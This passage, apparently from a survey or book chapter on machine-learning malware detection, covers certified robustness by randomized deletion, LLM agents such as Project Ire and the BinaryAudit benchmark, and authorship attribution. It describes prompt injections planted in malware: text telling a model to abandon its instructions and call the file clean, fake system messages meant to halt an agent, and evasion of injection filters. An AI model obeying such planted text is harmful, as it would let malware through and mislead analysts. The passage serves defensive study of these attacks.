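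For an inserted patch, the guarantee depends on where the bytes go. If the attacker adds 600 bytes at the end, the existing chunks stay the same and the patch creates two new ones, so the vote is at least 14 to 8. But inserting a single byte near the start shifts everything after it by one byte and changes nearly all 20 chunks, so the guarantee no longer applies. Huang and colleagues add that many published attacks change a program in several places, which also breaks the assumption of a single patch.

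### Deleting bytes at random

Huang and colleagues solved the problem of shifted bytes with randomized deletion. They make many copies of a file, delete each byte of each copy with a fixed probability d, and close up the gaps. A version of MalConv trained on files with bytes deleted in this way then classifies each copy, and the file gets the label that the majority of copies received.

To see why this limits an attacker, suppose the attacker inserts r bytes. The chance that random deletion removes all of them is d^r. The copies from which they have all gone are just like copies of the original file, because the remaining bytes have closed up. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − d^r, can vote differently because of the attack. Replacing or deleting bytes leads to a similar argument. If μ is the share of copies that voted for the original answer, Huang and colleagues prove that after any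 r insertions, deletions or replacements

new share ≥ μ − (1 − d^r)

With two possible labels and an ordinary majority vote, the answer stays the same while the right-hand side is at least one half, which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log d

For example, if d is 99.5% and μ is 90%, then d^r is 0.606 after 100 changes, so the new share is at least 0.90 − (1 − 0.606) = 0.506. This lower bound is still above one half at 101 changes but falls below it at 102.

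Nobody can try every possible set of deletions, so Huang and colleagues use around a thousand random copies and replace μ with a cautious estimate. The certificate is therefore valid only with high probability. When the vote is too close, the detector gives no answer.

They tested the method on two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public archive with harmless files from a Windows 7 installation. VTFeed, which Lucas and colleagues also used, takes both malware and harmless files from submissions to the scanning service VirusTotal. The table gives accuracy on unaltered files and the median size of the certificate.

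| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certificate | Share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.012% |

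On Sleipnir2, 91% of files had both a correct answer and a certificate of at least 128 bytes. The median certificates are almost as large as the formula allows. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the formula can certify at most 138 changes, even if every copy agrees. A designer who wants a larger certificate from an ordinary majority vote therefore has to delete more of the file, which eventually lowers accuracy.

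An uneven voting threshold can help, because attackers usually want malware to pass as harmless and seldom the reverse. Huang and colleagues made it harder for a file to count as harmless, which raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing overall accuracy.

The accuracy on Sleipnir2 is surprisingly high. When 99.5% of the bytes are deleted, the chance that two neighbouring bytes both survive is 1 in 40,000, so hardly any instruction longer than a byte remains whole. The model is probably relying on the overall mix of byte values. It may also have learned to tell which source a file came from, as the Android detector did with app stores. That would explain why accuracy at the same deletion rate is 11 points lower on VTFeed, where both kinds of file come from one source. A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, even if the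 model reached it for a bad reason.

### Why a byte limit says little about a rewritten program

Small edits can be enough to evade a malware detector. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules, which detect malware by matching patterns, on some of the VTFeed programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule, so an attacker could escape it by changing those bytes. A certificate of 128 bytes would guarantee that edits this small could not evade the learned detector.

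However, the attacks in this field are usually much larger. Lucas and colleagues limited the displacement attack to 1% of the file at the smallest setting, which is about 80 times the median certificate on VTFeed. Some attacks make millions of edits. Recompiling a program with a different optimisation setting can also change most of its code without any intention to deceive, and the number of changed bytes then doesn't indicate whether the program still does the same job.

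Huang and colleagues also tested their detector against six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. Four of the six produced files far outside the certified range. Randomized deletion still gave the lowest success rate for four of the attacks, and it reduced the displacement attack's success rate by 20 percentage points. The certificate does not cover files outside the certified range, so a better adaptive attack could overturn those results.

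A certified range defined by a limit on byte changes also includes files that it should leave out. Changing one bit can make a malicious program harmless, but if that change is within the range, the detector must still label the program malicious. Huang and colleagues accept that the range includes broken and harmless programs, because nobody knows how to describe exactly the set of files that behave like the original.

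Counting whole instructions instead of bytes would bring the limit closer to how attackers work. Huang and colleagues' method allows this by using a disassembler to divide the file into instructions before deletion. The guarantee then depends on the disassembler. Misleading padding can confuse some disassemblers, so a single edit by an attacker could count as many.

The proof also covers classifiers with more than two labels, so a designer could in principle certify an authorship classifier, but Huang and colleagues tested only malware detection. An authorship classifier would have to recognise a programmer from the few instructions left in each copy, and the certificate would need to be large enough to cover inserted library calls, each of which causes several other changes to the file.

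## When a language model analyses the program

The tools described so far turn a file into numbers and return a label or a score. A large language model can instead work as an agent, a program that calls other software, reads the results as text and uses them to choose its next step. To examine a binary, the agent might list the library functions the program uses, ask a decompiler for the C-like code of a function that calls one of them, and continue until it can write a verdict. An agent doesn't need features chosen in advance, but no one can be sure which parts of the file it will read.

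*Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) describes a setup in which a connector called GhidraMCP lets a language model operate the Ghidra decompiler. The model keeps no record between steps, so the software sends it the entire conversation each time. Text from the suspect file therefore reaches the model in the same input as the analyst's instructions.

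### Project Ire

Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft announced in August 2025, classifies software as malicious or benign without human help. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. The analysis tools angr and Ghidra then reconstruct the control-flow graph. The language model works through the program function by function, calling further tools and adding each result to a log. A validator, which draws on statements by human reverse engineers, can check the claims in the final report against this log. In one case, the model wrongly claimed that a function was there to hinder debugging, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

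Microsoft reported two tests, with precision and recall calculated for malicious files.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify the hard files, which were waiting for an expert. The hard files were also newer than the models' training data. Microsoft does not say whether the drivers were too, so the models may have learned about some of them during training.

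Precision depends on how common malware is among the files. The published rates imply that a little over half the files in each test were malicious. If only 1% of the hard files had been malicious, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 6%.

Microsoft says the system was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a piece of malware. Mike Walker, a research manager there, told Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the system had several times contradicted a human expert and been right. He did not say how many times it had contradicted an expert and been wrong. Microsoft planned to use the system in its Defender security product, but the announcement, last modified in March 2026, gives no results from that use.

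### Searching for planted backdoors

A different task is to find a few malicious lines in an otherwise legitimate program. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark for this task. The researchers added backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access, to open-source network programs such as the web server lighttpd. They gave agents the stripped binaries and free tools, including Ghidra and radare2. In most tasks the agent had to say whether the file contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it. The researchers thought a skilled human could find these backdoors relatively easily.

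The best model in the original results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean files, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time.

These scores date from February 2026. The leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, also lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reached 46% with no false alarms at its highest reasoning setting, but only 9% without it. The newer GPT-5.4 reached 18% at its highest setting. The leaderboard lists no models newer than GPT-5.4, so it is a poor guide to those released since. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a higher score of 65%, but this covers all 33 tasks, including easier ones such as operating a decompiler. An average run took 45 minutes and cost about $4.30.

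False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files contain one. A tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates would find 49 of them and wrongly flag about 17,000 clean files, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, which would mean at most about one false alarm in this example. The benchmark is far too small to show that a model meets this target. Even 100 runs on clean files without a false alarm would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

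In one failed task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function in the network program dnsmasq that ran an attacker's commands, but classed it as a normal feature for running scripts. The model never traced the commands to their source, a network packet. A single solve rate does not distinguish this failure from never opening the function. *Reveree* (2026) argues that such a rate is not enough to evaluate these agents.

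In one successful task, Claude Opus 4.5 found that one of lighttpd's libraries imported a function for running shell commands. It traced the import to a function whose name mentioned a debug header, treated the name as suspicious, and confirmed the backdoor in the decompiled code. An attacker could easily have chosen a less suspicious name, but hiding the import would have taken more work.

### Text meant for the analyst

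A language model interprets the names and strings in a file as language, so the author of a suspect program can plant instructions for the model in them. This is called prompt injection. The attack works if the model treats this data as instructions, as ndisasm did when it decoded a file name as a multiplication, but here the attacker can write in plain English.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows malware prototype uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. It contained text telling a model to abandon its instructions and report that the file was clean. The text failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued their analysis. Much of the program seemed unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

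A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reported a more elaborate attempt in working malware, which the company linked with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. The file contained 38 fake system messages about errors such as a lack of memory, formatted to look like an analysis tool's own. SentinelLABS thinks they were meant to make an agent stop or refuse the analysis, but reports no test of whether they worked. An agent that gives up could help the attacker if the system lets unexamined files through, so designers should send unfinished cases to a human.

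### Controlled tests

Crawford and colleagues planted text in four small programs to make an agent describe each one as a different program. The text imitated the record of an earlier step in the agent's own analysis. One program printed a greeting, but the agent reported that it printed Fibonacci numbers. The researchers developed the text using a small model, Qwen3-8B, and two of the files also misled the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. They admit that a human analyst would easily notice the long, unnecessary string.

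A filter can look for planted text before the model receives it. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested such filters on 20 altered programs. When they changed the angle brackets around the planted text to square brackets, a rule that searched for angle brackets missed all 20 programs, and 8 of them still misled Qwen3-8B. A trained detector recognised all 20 programs from their lists of stored strings, but it flagged only 15 of 24 altered functions in the decompiler's output, which the agent reads when it examines a function.

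Crawford and McClure then made the attack adaptive by searching for text that could both pass the detector and mislead the agent. They succeeded for 13 of the 20 programs, even though the detector checked the decompiler's output.

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested two larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 20 harmless programs. Each program had a clean version and one with planted text that called for an unsafe action. The models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases with the planted text, and each model did so in at least 15 of its 20. Neither model proposed it for any clean version.

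The effect was much weaker in other setups. In a later experiment, the planted text reached the same two models through real analysis tools, and neither proposed the unsafe action in any of 32 cases. Santos-Grueiro also made 11,520 calls to four models in an exploratory study. With no safeguards, the models accepted the false claim or instruction about 4 percentage points more often when planted material was present, but the confidence interval included zero.

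Models also differ in how well they resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a general benchmark that does not measure resistance during binary analysis. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The 15-attempt rate is more relevant because a malware author who can use the same model may test many versions in private.

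### Checking what the model reports

A tool can label everything in a file as data and keep it apart from the analyst's instructions, which is the equivalent, for a language model, of parsing the file first. Santos-Grueiro found that this reduced the number of unsafe proposals from 35 to 15, so the file's text still had some influence on the models.

A second safeguard, ordinary software outside the model, checked each proposed action against a list of what the analyst had allowed. It refused all 15 unsafe proposals and approved all 40 matching requests from the analyst. However, only 8 of those 40 cases met the standard for a successful analysis.

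Controlling an agent's actions doesn't prevent it from making a false report. Suppose a harmless program contains a string that mentions password theft. Three tools, including a string extractor and a decompiler, may all display the string, and the agent may count it as three pieces of evidence even though it comes from one place in the file. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a rule that counted such repeats separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims, while a rule that counted them once accepted none. Both rules accepted all 40 well-supported claims.

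The difference was larger when Santos-Grueiro combined the output of three real tools. The rule that counted repeats separately accepted all 32 false claims, and the rule that counted them once accepted none. The second rule needs a reliable record of where each piece of evidence came from. It also cannot show that evidence from different places is independent, because an attacker controls the whole file.

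The kind of evidence therefore matters as well as the amount. Under Santos-Grueiro's rules, a string is evidence only that the text is present. A claim that the program can do something may need support from code that the program can reach, and a claim that it did something may need a record of a run. Adding a misleading string, like forging Olympic Destroyer's header, is easier for an attacker than changing how the program works.

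Running the program can expose some false reports. Running Crawford and colleagues' greeting program once would have shown that it did not print Fibonacci numbers. But a run may reveal nothing if a backdoor waits for a particular network packet, or if the program detects that it is being observed. Check Point's sample looked for signs of a virtual machine, which analysts often use to run malware safely.

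Project Ire's validator checks a report mainly against the system's own log. If planted text has distorted the log, the report may agree with the log and still be wrong. Microsoft reports no test of this. BinaryAudit did not heavily obfuscate its backdoors, and its published results include no tests on files with text meant to mislead agents. The controlled studies used such text, but in small or artificial programs. They do not show how well an agent would find real malware whose author had both hidden the code and planted misleading text.

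### When a language model wrote the code

Language models also write programs, which makes authorship harder to define and identify. If a programmer describes what a program should do and a model writes all of it, the code may reflect the model's style more than the programmer's.

SentinelLABS judged that an installation script inside macOS.Gaslight was consistent with a language model's output because it contained many emojis and very regular comment headings. The comments survived because the script was stored as text inside the binary. Most compiled code has no comments, so this clue would not help with it. SentinelLABS gives no error rate for the judgment, and people can also write scripts in this style.

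Caliskan and colleagues and Ali and colleagues measured accuracy mainly on programs by human contestants. Their figures do not show how accurate the method would be after a language model had written or restyled the code. A simple calculation gives a pessimistic case. Suppose a model rewrites a share q of the programs so thoroughly that the classifier can only guess their authors. With N equally likely authors and an ordinary accuracy of a, the new accuracy is

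(1 − q) × a + q / N

Under these assumptions, the 63% accuracy that Ali and colleagues found for 100 authors would fall to 32% if a model rewrote half the programs. The real fall could be smaller, because some of a programmer's choices, such as how to divide a task into functions, might survive the rewriting.

A programmer could also ask a language model to imitate another programmer's style, as Simko and colleagues' volunteers did by hand with source code. Their results do not show whether a model would do as well, or how much of the imitation would remain after compilation.
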